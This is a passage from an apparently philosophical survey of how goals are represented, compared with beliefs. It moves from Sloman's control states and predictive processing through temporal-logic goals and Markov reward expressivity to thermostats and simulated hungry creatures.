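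Velleman holds that beliefs differ from assumptions because mental mechanisms regulate beliefs to keep them true. He also wrote that beliefs are caused by what they represent, while choices cause what they represent. This second claim is too simple if taken literally, since a woman's belief that her relationship isn't working may help to end it, and tomorrow's weather doesn't cause today's beliefs about it. But the idea that something in the mind works to keep beliefs accurate is useful, and it poses a problem for Sloman's view.

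### Sloman's versions on the same cases

Sobel and Copp leave room for defining beliefs and desires by what they do. They suggest that each has many roles, including roles in inference, which a difference in direction of fit alone will not capture. Sloman offers a broader definition of this kind, though one of its two versions works better than the other.

The 2001 version, in which a detected mismatch tends to change either the representation or the world, has most of the same problems as Smith's. Fred's belief doesn't change when he sees the clouds, and Sue's desire changes to fit the score, so the definition seems to misclassify both. Sloman would answer that control states are dispositions, which other states can override. Fred's trust in the forecast overrides the usual effect of seeing black clouds, and Sue's dislike of losing overrides the usual effect of wanting a team to win. That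 is plausible for both of them, but again it doesn't help with Jim, whose belief has no mismatch to respond to.

"Detecting a mismatch" also sounds rather like coming to believe that not-p. This isn't a problem for a thermostat, because an engineer can identify the part that compares the reading with the setting without asking whether the device believes anything. But a person relies on many other beliefs to tell a real mismatch from a merely apparent one.

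The 2003 version, in which belief-like states have the function of supplying information that desire-like states can use, does better. It says nothing about contrary perceptions. Fred goes out without an umbrella, although he wants to stay dry. If he had merely wished for a dry day, he would have had every reason to take one. The state is therefore supplying information, however stubborn it may be. Jim uses his belief about 2 + 2 when he checks a bill. (His belief can't fail to match reality, which Scheutz and Sloman required of any representation. But Jim's memory for sums could also hold the error 7 × 8 = 54, so presumably the requirement applies to the kind of state and not to each example of it.)

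Sloman's definition allows for desires that fade, because it doesn't mention how long desires last, and for satisfied desires, because it covers preserving as well as changing. Sue's desire is still a slightly awkward case. It may get her to buy a scarf and shout, but neither will do much to the score, and she doesn't want to bribe the referee, so it is hard to say what the desire has the function of changing. Sloman could say that it comes from a general capacity for wanting things, whose function is to get people to act. That may be right, but then some desires lack the function by which he defines desires.

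### Which definition comes first?

Sloman explains belief-like states in terms of desire-like ones but not the reverse, so he avoids the circularity in Smith's account. However, this makes desire-like states very common. For example, pacemaker cells in the heart produce a signal whose function is to make a muscle contract, and that signal appears to be a desire-like state under the 2003 definition. Requiring desire-like states to use information about the world could exclude the signal, but then each kind of state would appear in the definition of the other.

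This kind of circularity can be harmless. Locks and keys are defined in terms of each other, but one can explain both at once by describing what they do to a door. Similarly, one could define belief-like and desire-like states together, by what they jointly do between sensing and acting. Nobody could then identify one without the other, so a biologist who wanted to show that a cell had a desire-like state would also have to find something in the cell that supplied information to that state.

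Putting desire first raises another problem, because people remember plenty of facts that serve no desire, such as the name of a shop that closed forty years ago. Sloman can reply that such facts might still prove useful. Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) presents a harder case, the Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground and unable to act, but who have beliefs about the weather and hope for sunshine. If such creatures are possible, nothing in them has the function of changing anything. Sloman's definitions then imply that they have no desire-like states, and therefore no belief-like ones, but it seems odd to deny that they believe it is raining.

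That counts against the definition as an account of belief in general, but it matters less for a theory of goals, because a creature that can't produce, preserve or prevent anything has little use for goals.

### What keeps a belief accurate?

Something has to correct a belief when it is wrong, just as someone has to move the mark on a ship's chart when a star sighting shows that the ship is ten miles away from it. In a mind, the mechanism that does this has the function of getting the system to change one of its own states. Sloman's 2003 definition of desire-like states covers changes inside the system as well as outside it, so this mechanism is itself desire-like. The feature that was supposed to distinguish beliefs, that they are made to fit the world, therefore depends on something desire-like.

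The belief is about the ship's position, while the correcting mechanism acts on the belief, so being corrected this way doesn't make the belief a desire. This resembles Humberstone's account, with a mechanism in place of an intention. It suits simple creatures better because a mechanism can correct a state without the creature thinking about beliefs.

To correct a belief, though, the mechanism needs information about whether the belief is accurate. That information comes from another belief-like state, which may also be wrong and need correcting. To stop this regress, some states must follow the world without any correction, as the metal strip in the thermostat bends when it gets warm. The mechanism also doesn't need a goal in the strict sense. It may make beliefs more accurate without representing accuracy, just as a filter can clean water without representing clean water.

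### Goals as predictions

Some neuroscientists and philosophers would not treat goals as a separate class of representation. According to predictive processing, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the philosopher Andy Clark and others, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual input. It can do this by revising the prediction or by acting to make the input match it.

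On this theory, when someone reaches for a cup, the brain predicts the sensations of an outstretched arm. The arm is still at the person's side, so the prediction is wrong, and reflexes move the arm until the sensations match it. The brain must give little weight to the evidence that the arm hasn't moved yet, or it would drop the prediction instead. A goal is then a prediction that the brain keeps while the body moves to make it true. In *Whatever next?* (2013), Clark described the resulting picture of the mind as a "desert landscape", with expectations where other theories have goals and rewards.

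Nicholas Shea replied in the same year that perception and action may use the same computations but still differ in direction of fit. In perception the prediction changes to fit the world, and in action it serves as a fixed target. This seems right even though the theory calls both states predictions, and it brings the theory very close to Scheutz and Sloman's definition.

The word "prediction" is misleading for many goals. Someone who buys a lottery ticket wants to win but expects to lose. If the desire is a prediction of winning, the person is predicting both outcomes, and the theory needs a way to keep the two predictions separate so that only the prediction of losing affects what the person plans to spend.

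Colin Klein raised a related worry in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018). An animal that sought only to reduce prediction error could find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would be hard to predict. The usual answer is that animals innately expect to eat and move about, so a starving animal in a dark room is in a very surprising state. Klein argued that the ways of building this answer into a predictive system either don't fit the evidence or require impossible amounts of computation. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) likewise argues that such theories leave important parts of thought and behaviour unexplained. Clark has defended the predictive view against the charge that it leaves no room for desire, but making room for desire weakens its challenge to the distinction between goals and beliefs.

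### Why have both beliefs and values?

A mind with only one kind of state would be simpler, so why should minds have both beliefs and values? Wei Dai (2009) asked this in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. People tend to think that beliefs can be right or wrong in a way that values can't. The post's example is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would work out what humanity would want if its false beliefs were corrected, while treating humanity's values with much more respect. If the line between beliefs and values is partly arbitrary, so is the choice of what to correct.

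Wei Dai approached the question through expected utility theory, the standard mathematical theory of rational choice. It represents an agent by a probability function P, which says how likely each possible outcome is, and a utility function U, which says how much the agent values it. The agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, given an option, and adds up the results:

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × U(outcome)

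The agent then picks the option with the highest total. P looks like belief and U looks like value.

This only works if the agent's preferences satisfy Independence, meaning that what the agent prefers in one possible world doesn't depend on what happens in others. For example, if a coin toss decides which fruit someone gets, and they prefer an apple to an orange when the coin lands heads, they should prefer it whatever they would have got on tails. Someone who wanted the two results to differ would violate Independence, because their preference on heads would depend on which fruit tails would bring. A preference for a game can depend on which console one owns without violating Independence, because the game and the console are in the same world. Human preferences seem to satisfy Independence at least roughly, which Wei Dai found puzzling.

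Even when preferences can be divided into a probability function P and a utility function U, there is more than one way to divide them. Wei Dai credits Vladimir Nesov with observing that two probability functions can replace P and U, and that these two can then be mixed until it is unclear which represents beliefs. Suppose, for example, that someone is deciding whether to go for a walk. Walking in sun, walking in rain, staying in while it is sunny and staying in while it rains each have a probability of 25%, and their utilities are 6, 0, 2 and 2, respectively.

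Multiply each probability by its utility and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. This gives a second function, Q, with the values 60%, 0%, 20% and 20%. To rank the options, divide each option's share of Q by its share of P. Walking gets 60/50, or 1.2, and staying in gets 40/50, or 0.8, so walking wins, as it did before. Now replace P with the average of P and Q. Walking gets 60/55 and staying in gets 40/45, so walking still wins. Turning the new pair back into probabilities and utilities gives a different person who makes the same choice:

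| | Chance of sun on a walk | Utility of a sunny walk | Utility of a wet walk | Utility of staying in | Expected utility of walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 50% | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Mixed description | 77% | 3.2 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |

The person in the second row likes sunny walks less but is more confident of getting one. They also think sun is more likely if they walk than if they stay in, which makes them look like a wishful thinker. Both descriptions fit the same ranking of the options, so the ranking can't show which is correct. Choosing between them requires knowing how the person's mind stores and changes the information, which is where Sloman thought the difference between goals and beliefs lay.

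The comments on Wei Dai's post suggest one reason for a mind to keep goals and beliefs separate. If a mind stores probabilities and utilities, new evidence changes only the probabilities, whereas a mind that stores two probability functions has to update both. Separate beliefs are also easier to share. A person who trusts a friend's judgement can adopt the friend's conclusion about the weather without adopting the friend's fondness for walking. These reasons show that the separation is convenient, but they don't show that every mind must be built this way.

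One commenter argued that evolution favored animals that held on to goals such as food and sex, and did not revise them in the light of experience, because those animals left more descendants. Another objected that experience changes values all the time. For example, a dog that is poked with a hot poker whenever it barks will come to value barking less. The first replied that the dog's values haven't changed, because it still wants to avoid pain and has only learned that barking leads to it. But the training may have only weakened the connections in the dog's brain that lead to barking, and that change could equally well count as a lost value or a new belief.

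## What form can the representation of a goal take?

The connections in a dog's brain that lead to barking need not stand for barking or for anything else. By contrast, an owner who wants to keep the dog quiet until the baby wakes could easily switch to wanting the cat quiet until the baby wakes, or the dog quiet until noon. Oatley and Johnson-Laird would call a representation that allows such changes "symbolic", because its internal structure helps determine what it stands for. It isn't obvious that every goal must take this form. Researchers have also modelled aims as settings on a scale, numerical rewards and computer programs, which differ in which states of affairs they can specify.

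### Building goals from parts

A system with symbolic goals can build new goals out of old ones. Suppose it can represent a cup, a plate, a shelf, a table, and the relation of one thing being on another. It can then represent the cup being on the shelf and the plate being on the table. It can also represent the cup being on the table and the plate being on the shelf, even if it has never come across those arrangements. If it can also represent "not" and "and", it can form an unlimited number of goals. A system that used a separate, unstructured signal for each goal would need a new signal for every new goal, and its signal for the cup being on the table would not help it work out what to do about the plate.

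A goal whose representation has parts can also combine with beliefs. Hobbs and Gordon, in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, write goals in first-order logic, a formal language for describing things and their relations. One of their rules is that an agent who wants a result, and believes that an action causes it, will ordinarily want to perform that action. Someone who wants a light on, and believes that flipping a switch will turn it on, comes to want to flip the switch. The belief may be false; the switch may work the fan instead. The rule also has exceptions, because there may be several ways to get the light on and the person needs only one. But the rule can apply only because the goal and the belief both contain the same description, that the light is on.

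In Hobbs and Gordon's theory, a goal is usually a type of situation that many particular events would satisfy. For example, a person who wants a cup of tea does not normally want one particular cup. The theory is meant to describe how people *think* they think, so it is not evidence that brains contain formulas, but it does show how much ordinary reasoning about goals relies on goals having parts.

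### Changing a state and holding one

A goal can be to change a state of affairs, by producing a new one, or to preserve an existing one. Preventing a state is a way of preserving, because it preserves the opposite state. For example, a climber who prevents a fall keeps it true that they have not fallen.

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright set out the possibilities in *Act and Ability*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963). Let p mean that a door is open. The door may be open or shut at each of two successive moments, which gives four elementary acts. The last column of the table adds a matching goal for each act, written in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time.

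| Door before | Door after | Von Wright's name | Change or hold | Matching goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | Open | Doing p | Change | Eventually p (◇p) |
| Open | Shut | Destroying p | Change | Eventually not p (◇¬p) |
| Open | Open | Preserving p | Hold | Always p (□p) |
| Shut | Shut | Suppressing p | Hold | Always not p (□¬p) |

"Doing" here is production and "suppressing" is prevention. Destroying p is just producing not-p.

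Von Wright attached conditions to these acts. Nobody can open a door that is already open, and if a spring pulls the door open, nobody has opened it. Similarly, a person keeps a door open only if it would otherwise have shut. A goal doesn't have to meet this last condition, since someone can want a door to stay open even when nothing would shut it.

A goal of production, such as opening a door, has the form "eventually p", which is true if p holds at some time from now on. The system achieves this goal as soon as the door opens and can then discard it, but without a deadline, no amount of waiting will show that the goal has failed. A goal of preservation, such as keeping the door open, has the form "always p", which is true if p holds at every time from now on. This goal fails as soon as the door shuts, and the system has to keep it because it is never finally achieved.

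Engineers make much the same distinction when they specify what software should do. In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde (2001) says that goals to achieve or cease something generate behaviour, while goals to maintain or avoid something restrict it. For instance, a train that never leaves the depot meets the requirement that its doors never open while it is moving, but not the requirement that it reach the next station. "Restrict" fits less well when outside forces keep interfering, because avoiding something can then take a lot of action, as it does for a climber trying not to fall from a steep face.

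Many everyday goals combine "eventually" and "always". Someone who comes home to a cold house wants it to become warm and then stay warm, which in temporal logic is "eventually always p" (◇□p). A gardener who wants the tomatoes watered again and again has a goal of the form "always eventually p" (□◇p).

If the content of a goal can include time and negation, all of these goals can be described as making something true. The climber's goal is to make "always not fallen" true. Falling is represented in this goal, but only as part of what the climber has to make true, so we don't have to choose between saying that the goal represents falling and saying that it represents staying on the rock. The world is still meant to change to fit the representation.

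However, only a system that can represent negation and time can use this solution. In a simpler system, the difference between changing a state and holding it would have to lie in how the system uses a representation. For example, a thermostat can hold a temperature without a symbol for "always" because its circuit keeps responding to the difference between the reading and the setting.

### The fox and the crow

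The computer scientist Robert Kowalski, in *A Logical Framework for Combining Goal-reduction, Condition-action Rules and More*, distinguishes achievement goals, maintenance goals and constraints. An achievement goal is to reach some future state, a maintenance goal is to keep the agent in a desired relationship with a changing world, and a constraint is to prevent an undesirable future state. The maintenance goals in Kowalski's examples are conditionals that produce achievement goals, although the definition suggests preservation.

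His main example is the fable of the fox who flatters a crow into dropping its cheese. The fox has the maintenance goal "If I become hungry, then I have food and I eat it." In temporal logic this is roughly "always, if I am hungry, then eventually I eat." When the fox notices that she is hungry, the observation matches the goal's condition, and she derives the achievement goal of having food and eating it, which any food would satisfy at this stage.

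Her beliefs connect this goal to something she can do. She believes that an animal has an object if it is near the object and picks it up, that she will be near the cheese if the crow has it and sings, and that the crow will sing if she praises it. She reasons backwards from having food to being near it, then to the crow singing, and then to praising the crow. In Kowalski's telling, she praises the crow, fails to pick up the cheese, tries again and eats it. That satisfies the achievement goal, but the maintenance goal remains for the next time she is hungry.

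The sentence is a goal because the fox treats it in its reasoning as something to make true. As with Sloman's example about jumping off objects, the sentence's structure does not make it a goal.

The structure also does not fully settle what the fox should do. In logic, a conditional is true whenever its condition is false, so, as Kowalski notes, the fox could also satisfy her goal by preventing herself from becoming hungry. Preventing the condition is sometimes the better course, as with "If there is a fire, I get help." But someone whose goal is "If a friend visits, I cook dinner" would miss the point by making sure that no friend ever visits. Kowalski's procedure avoids this because it only turns the conclusion of a conditional into a new goal. Part of what the fox is aiming at therefore depends on the procedure and is not stated in the sentence.

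### A temperature and a house

A set-point is the value that a feedback system drives a quantity towards, such as 20°C on a thermostat. It is useful because the system can subtract the measured temperature from it. The sign of the difference indicates whether the room is too cold or too warm, and the size indicates by how much.

Someone may want a house in which the kitchen opens onto the garden, the study is away from the street and two bedrooms are upstairs. Comparing an existing house with this goal yields a list of faults, such as a kitchen on the wrong side, rather than an amount. The mismatch may also have to increase before it can decrease. To move the kitchen, for example, the builders may have to knock down a wall that was in the right place.

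A thermostat can use a single number to represent its goal because neighbouring numbers stand for neighbouring temperatures. One could also number every possible floor plan, but plans 40,312 and 40,313 might have very different layouts, so subtracting one plan number from another would give builders no useful information. They would have to look up the plan itself, which is a structured representation.

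A goal could also be an attractor. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, and an attractor is a state, or set of states, that the system tends towards from a range of starting points. For example, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, which is its attractor. Similarly, wanting a certain house might just mean that a person's mind and surroundings tend towards a state in which the person has it.

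Sloman doubts that an attractor could function as a structured goal. In *The Mind as a Control System*, he objected that the usual picture, which treats the state of the whole system as a single point moving through a space, obscures the mind's many separate states. A person can keep the same plan for a house while their mood, hunger and beliefs about the price of bricks all change. He also objected that such a space normally has a fixed number of dimensions, while plans and descriptions vary in structure. Adding a third bedroom to a plan adds a new part with its own relations to the other parts, rather than just changing the plan's value on an existing dimension.

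Nor could an attractor serve as a plan that someone merely considers, because any system within its range moves towards it.

Attractors can still help to store a goal. In a common kind of computer memory, each bit is stored in a circuit with two stable states. Each state is an attractor because the circuit returns to it after a small disturbance. A computer can store an entire floor plan in such circuits, but the attractors hold the plan, and the finished house is not one of them. Sloman's objections apply to the idea that a tendency to end up with the house could itself represent the house. They seem right, because the tendency has no parts corresponding to the kitchen or the study.

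### Combining goals is not combining behaviour

A person who wants to run the Boston Marathon and avoid injury can combine these goals into one, running it without getting injured. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use this example to argue that goals are compositional, meaning that they combine with one another and with knowledge in ways that affect behaviour systematically. The runner will still go on practice runs but will lengthen them gradually. If she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch.

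Behaviours do not combine in the same way as the goals they serve. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that in one situation wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece off to one side, and in another wants the big piece and a small pink piece off to the other side. In each case, the best path bends to pick up the small piece on the way. If the rat averaged the two paths, it might walk straight to the big piece and miss both small ones. If it combined the goals and then worked out a path, it would collect all three. So a system that stored only well-practised movements could not get the right behaviour for the joint goal just by blending them.

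Abel and Ho borrow the terms *syntax*, for the form of a goal and the rules for combining it with others, and *semantics*, for what it means. Two goals can differ in form but mean much the same. Similar behaviour would satisfy both "eat out less" and "cook at home more", but the second is easier to plan from, because thinking of one dish to cook is easier than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. A goal to prevent something may likewise be harder to act on than an equivalent goal to preserve something.

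Abel and Ho take the meaning of a goal to be a preference ordering over policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. This differs from the view that a goal represents a state of affairs. Suppose a kettle has a light that is on exactly when the water is heating. A robot that wants the light on and a robot that wants the water to heat would rank every policy in that kitchen the same way, even though they want different things. Their rankings would differ only if they also covered kitchens where the bulb is broken.

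### Can a reward express any goal?

Abel and Ho's main example of a goal language comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of such a signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this among the field's dogmas. (Whether a mind needs rewards in order to have motives is a separate question, and Sloman thinks it does not.)

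Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis mathematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A reward function is *Markov* if the reward depends only on the current step, such as the present state and action, and not on earlier history. The paper proved that in some environments, for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward function makes all the acceptable policies best and all the others worse.

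One of their examples has two states and two actions. In everyday terms, suppose a shop assistant works a morning and an afternoon shift every day and wears a red or a blue shirt for each. The shirt doesn't affect which shift comes next. A policy fixes one colour for mornings and one for afternoons, and the manager accepts any policy in which the two colours differ. A Markov reward function assigns four numbers: a for red in the morning, b for blue in the morning, c for red in the afternoon and d for blue in the afternoon.

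| Morning | Afternoon | Acceptable? | Reward per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | a + d |
| Blue | Red | Yes | b + c |
| Red | Red | No | a + c |
| Blue | Blue | No | b + d |

The two acceptable policies earn a + b + c + d between them, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have the larger total. The totals are equal, so no choice of values for a, b, c and d can work. Giving later rewards less weight doesn't change this, because it shrinks c and d equally in every row.

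The manager can still get acceptable behaviour. If a and d are 1 and the others are 0, wearing red and then blue earns 2 a day, the most possible. But wearing blue and then red earns 0, less than either unacceptable policy earns. The manager can't express a goal that leaves the choice between the two orders open.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general reason. A Markov reward function determines which actions are best in each state, and any policy that chooses only those actions is optimal. If both colours are best in the morning and both are best in the afternoon, all four policies are optimal. For the same reason, a Markov reward function cannot express the task "always go in the same direction", or make it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

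These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward function. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also found an efficient procedure that constructs a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. Abel and Ho later restated the theorem as applying to every finite environment, which is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest always works.

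Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a Markov reward function is enough. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Four of their conditions come from standard utility theory: the agent can compare any two prospects, its preferences don't run in circles, they satisfy Independence, and they are continuous, so that some gamble between a better and a worse prospect is exactly as good as one in between. The fifth condition, Temporal γ-Indifference, concerns what happens when the same experience t comes before two different histories, A and B. In terms of utilities, it requires that

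u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. An earlier experience may shrink the difference between two histories, but it can't reverse it.

The manager's goal breaks this rule. If A is a blue afternoon and B is a red one, then u(A) − u(B) must be positive after a red morning, when A is better, and negative after a blue morning, when B is better.

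One remedy is to describe the assistant's situation more fully. If "afternoon after a red morning" and "afternoon after a blue morning" count as different states, the manager can reward a change of colour. The theorem therefore limits what rewards can do under a given description of the world, not what numbers can do in general. If a reward may depend on the whole history, the four standard conditions are enough, though a limited agent may not be able to remember that much. Another remedy is to keep two scores, one for red and one for blue, and require at least one point a day on each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) examines reward functions like this, which give several numbers at once.

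Some goals also fail the standard conditions. Suppose a courier firm wants to make as many deliveries as it can while keeping expected damage below a limit. A fast, rough route may exceed the limit if the firm always uses it, but not if the firm tosses a coin to choose between it and a very gentle route. Mixing in the gentle route can therefore reverse the firm's preference between the rough route and a slower one, which violates Independence. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* adds that a reward can't encode goals that an agent can't compare or measure in common terms. For example, someone who values both justice and mercy may be unable to say how much of one would make up for a loss of the other.

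### Goals as programs

Gareth Wild set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park. No single position of his car would achieve this goal, and a space counts as progress only if he hasn't parked there before. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, use his case to show how much richer human goals are than the target states common in reinforcement learning. They propose representing such goals as programs that read a record of what someone has done and return a score. Such a program could easily handle the shirts by giving a point for each day on which the assistant wears both colours.

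To collect examples, they asked people to invent single-player games in a virtual model of a child's bedroom full of toys. They translated the 98 games by hand into a formal language with terms for relations, such as one object's being in another, and for time, such as "then" and "until". Ignoring which objects were involved, the five most common patterns accounted for 47.5% of all occurrences, and three of them together describe throwing a ball into a bin. But half of the 126 patterns appeared only once. In one game, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk, which combines one goal of production with two of prevention.

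Davidson and colleagues also built a model that generates new games by altering and recombining programs. A hundred people rated its games alongside human ones. When a generated game was of the same general type as a human one, its ratings did not differ significantly on any of seven measures, including fun and creativity. When it was of a type that no person had invented, raters found it less human-like and harder to understand. One such game combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks, which made sense separately but not together. Rules for combining parts allow many goals that people are unlikely to adopt, so people must have some further way of choosing among them.

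The study shows that programs can describe a wide range of human goals, but it is weaker evidence that people store their goals as programs. The participants described their games in ordinary language, and the researchers chose the formal language and translated the descriptions into it. The researchers had also asked for games with a score, which are easier to represent as a program that returns a number than a goal like being a good friend.

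## Does a goal built into the wiring count as a representation?

A sentence, a set-point or a program that scores a game has to exist somewhere, but a goal that comes from how an organism or machine is built may have no such location. For example, people blink when grit flies towards them, which protects the eye, but it is far from clear that anything in the reflex represents an unharmed eye.

The question is confusing partly because people call an aim "hardwired" in three different situations. First, an animal may be born with a goal already stored. Suppose a bird hatched with a record of its species' song and practised until its own singing matched it. The record would be innate but still explicit. Second, an aim may be implicit in the circuitry, as it seems to be in the blink reflex. Third, an animal may be born with a mechanism that makes goals. A baby who reaches for every new object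 was born with a tendency to form such wants, not with a want for a particular red cup.

Something can therefore be innate without being implicit, and a learned habit can be as implicit as a reflex. The bird's record is a representation whether it is innate or learned, and so is the baby's goal of getting the cup, if the baby has one. The dispute is about whether the circuitry counts as a representation too.

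### Needs and functions

In their 2003 chapter on affective states, Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz start from needs, and treat a need as a relation:

X needs Y, in context C, for P(X)

X is the system, Y is what it needs, C is the circumstances, and P(X) is some further fact about the system, such as its staying alive. A diver needs a tank of air under water but not on the beach. A salmon needs to get up a river to breed, but not to survive. We can't say what a salmon needs without specifying what it needs it for.

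On this definition even a rock has needs, since it must stay below its melting point to remain solid. But none of its parts has a function, because nothing in it registers the temperature or works to keep it cool. An eyelid does have a function in Sloman's sense, since closing it serves the animal's need to keep grit out of its eyes.

Sloman disagrees with Millikan about whether function depends on history. If an accident in a scrapyard produced a heater identical to one from a factory, Sloman would say that the switches that turn the two heaters off have the same function, because they do the same work for the same need. Millikan would say that the switch in the accidental heater has no function, because nobody designed it and no process selected it.

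Sloman's view lets an engineer attribute a function to a device without knowing its origin. It also allows a helpful mutation to have a function in the first animal that carries it. But without history, it is harder to tell a function from a lucky side effect. The sound of a heartbeat helps doctors find heart disease, which serves the patient's need to stay alive, yet hardly anyone would say that making a noise is a function of the heart.

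Failures are also hard for Sloman to explain. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), Bechtel describes a radiation leak detector whose alarms are all false because no leak ever occurs. Following Millikan, Bechtel holds that the alarms still represent leaks, which the detector's design history easily explains. Sloman would have to appeal to present facts instead, perhaps that the alarm would get people out of the building if there were a leak. That explanation works for a working detector, but less well for one that has always been defective and would not respond to a leak.

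The choice between these views matters little to the question about wiring, though, because on either one the blink reflex, like a kidney, can have a function without containing a goal.

### Direct and mediated control states

Whether the reflex contains a goal depends on a further distinction in the 2003 chapter, between direct and mediated control states. A direct control state leads from sensing to action without a separate stored item that stands for the need or fact. A mediated control state is held in an item that the system can create, store, change or remove. The test is whether the state can appear or disappear while the rest of the system stays intact. A driver can decide to buy petrol in the next town and then change her mind without otherwise changing, so her goal is mediated. The blink reflex is direct, because a surgeon would have to cut a nerve to remove it. Direct states are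 also called "implicit" and mediated states "explicit".

Fermentation in living cells is a very clear example of direct control. A cell breaks down sugar and uses the energy to turn a molecule called ADP into another, ATP. When the cell uses the energy in ATP, the ATP turns back into ADP, so plenty of ADP means that the cell has been using energy and needs more. Bechtel reports that researchers describe ADP as carrying this information, and its absence as registering that the cell has all the energy it can use. But ADP is also an ingredient of the fermentation reactions, so they slow down without it. The cell needs no separate mechanism to read the ADP level and adjust the rate of fermentation.

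The test needs care, because even a reflex involves something that comes and goes. When grit approaches the eye, a burst of activity travels along a nerve and then stops, while the rest of the nervous system stays intact. If that were enough, every reflex would count as mediated. But the burst is gone as soon as the eyelid moves, so the animal can't hold on to it until a better moment or while doing something else.

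This is presumably why Sloman's strict definition of a goal, as an enduring representation of a need, includes endurance. Other definitions refer to a state of affairs to be produced, preserved or prevented, rather than a need. In practice the two are similar, since representing a need for water as something to be met means representing having water as something to be produced. They differ for idle goals, such as balancing a spoon on one's nose. A person with that goal needs the spoon to stay there only in the weak sense that the trick requires it.

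Wiegman (2020), in *Emotional Actions Without Goals*, reached a similar view, starting instead from Michael Smith's argument that motivation requires desire. For Wiegman, a goal is a single representation that determines both how the agent selects its behaviour and what would count as success. A mental process might influence behaviour without such a representation, in which case the behaviour has no goal. A frightened animal's freezing could be an example. Its circuits select stillness, which tends to keep it safe, but perhaps nothing in the animal both selects that behaviour and specifies safety as success.

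### Three heaters

Three heaters show how the test works and where it becomes hard to apply. The first and simplest has a fixed cut-out, a metal strip that bends as it warms and breaks the circuit at 20°C. The second has a dial, like the thermostat Sloman used to explain belief-like and desire-like states. The third works out its own setting from the weather forecast and the time people usually come home. At three in the afternoon, it might store an instruction to have the room at 19°C by six.

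| | Fixed cut-out | Dial | Computed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the temperature | Strip and contact | Position of the dial | Number in memory |
| What can change it | A repairer with pliers | The user | The heater itself |
| Can a setting wait before taking effect? | No | No | Yes |
| Kind of control state | Direct | Borderline | Mediated |

Nothing in the heater with the fixed cut-out stands for 20°C. Its switch-off temperature depends on the metals in the strip and how far the strip has to bend. The setting can't be separated from the switch, even though a repairer could change it to 22°C by bending the contact a little. Removing the setting would mean the strip and contact had no particular position relative to each other, and then they would not be a switch.

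A dial changes a thermostat less than it seems to. In many old models, turning it just moves the contact, the same adjustment the repairer made with pliers. The setting resembles a goal in that it lasts, it varies independently of the room's temperature, and the room can fail to match it. But the heater can't create a setting or do without one, and whatever the dial points to takes effect at once. Whether this is a very simple goal or no goal at all seems to depend on how one chooses to define a goal.

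The computing heater is a clearer case. It can store 19°C at three o'clock, leave the number unused until five, and delete it if the owner tells it that nobody will be home, all without any change to its sensor, program or heating element. The stored number is a goal in the strict sense, although a very limited one. The heater doesn't need a warm room for its own survival, but the people in the house do need one, and the household, including the heater, can be the X in Sloman's formula.

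A goal can be permanent and innate and still be explicit. Suppose the makers write "20°C" into a chip that the heater can read but never alter, so the setting is built in, like the bird's inborn song. An engineer can still pull out the chip, and the program will run, find no setting and display an error. Whether the item can be separated in this way, by anyone, is a better test than whether the *system* can create or remove it. By that stricter test, sealing the chip at the factory would turn a representation into something else, which is hard to believe.

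Even the computing heater has aims that it doesn't store. Its makers may have written the program to choose settings that keep people comfortable at a low cost. But if the program contains only rules about forecasts and arrival times, nothing in it represents comfort. Explicit goals, such as these settings, can therefore depend on implicit aims.

### What does hunger represent?

An animal's hunger is harder to classify than a heater's setting, and Sloman's texts differ on what counts as a representation. In 2001, Scheutz and Sloman counted even a bare sensor reading as a limiting case of representation, but the 2003 chapter is stricter. An insect whose body runs short of food may start searching without encoding anything like "I need food".

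A simulation that Scheutz and Sloman ran in 2001 helps show where the disagreement lies. Simulated creatures searched a flat surface for food while avoiding lethal objects. At each step, a creature set its direction by adding the influences of the food and the dangers around it, each multiplied by a number called a gain. The simpler creatures had a constant gain for food. The others had an extra component, "hunger", that adjusted this gain according to their remaining energy. They therefore went after food when their energy was low, and tended to avoid both food and competitors when it was high.

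When five of each kind started together, the creatures with hunger nearly always took over. In an environment without lethal objects, an average of 17.2 of them were alive at the end, and none of the plainer kind were. The advantage depended on breeding, since the plainer creatures usually did slightly better in a version without offspring. Scheutz and Sloman credit all the creatures with "implicit goals" of survival and procreation. These describe what the whole arrangement tends to achieve, but they are not goals in the strict sense, because nothing inside any of the creatures represents surviving or having offspring.

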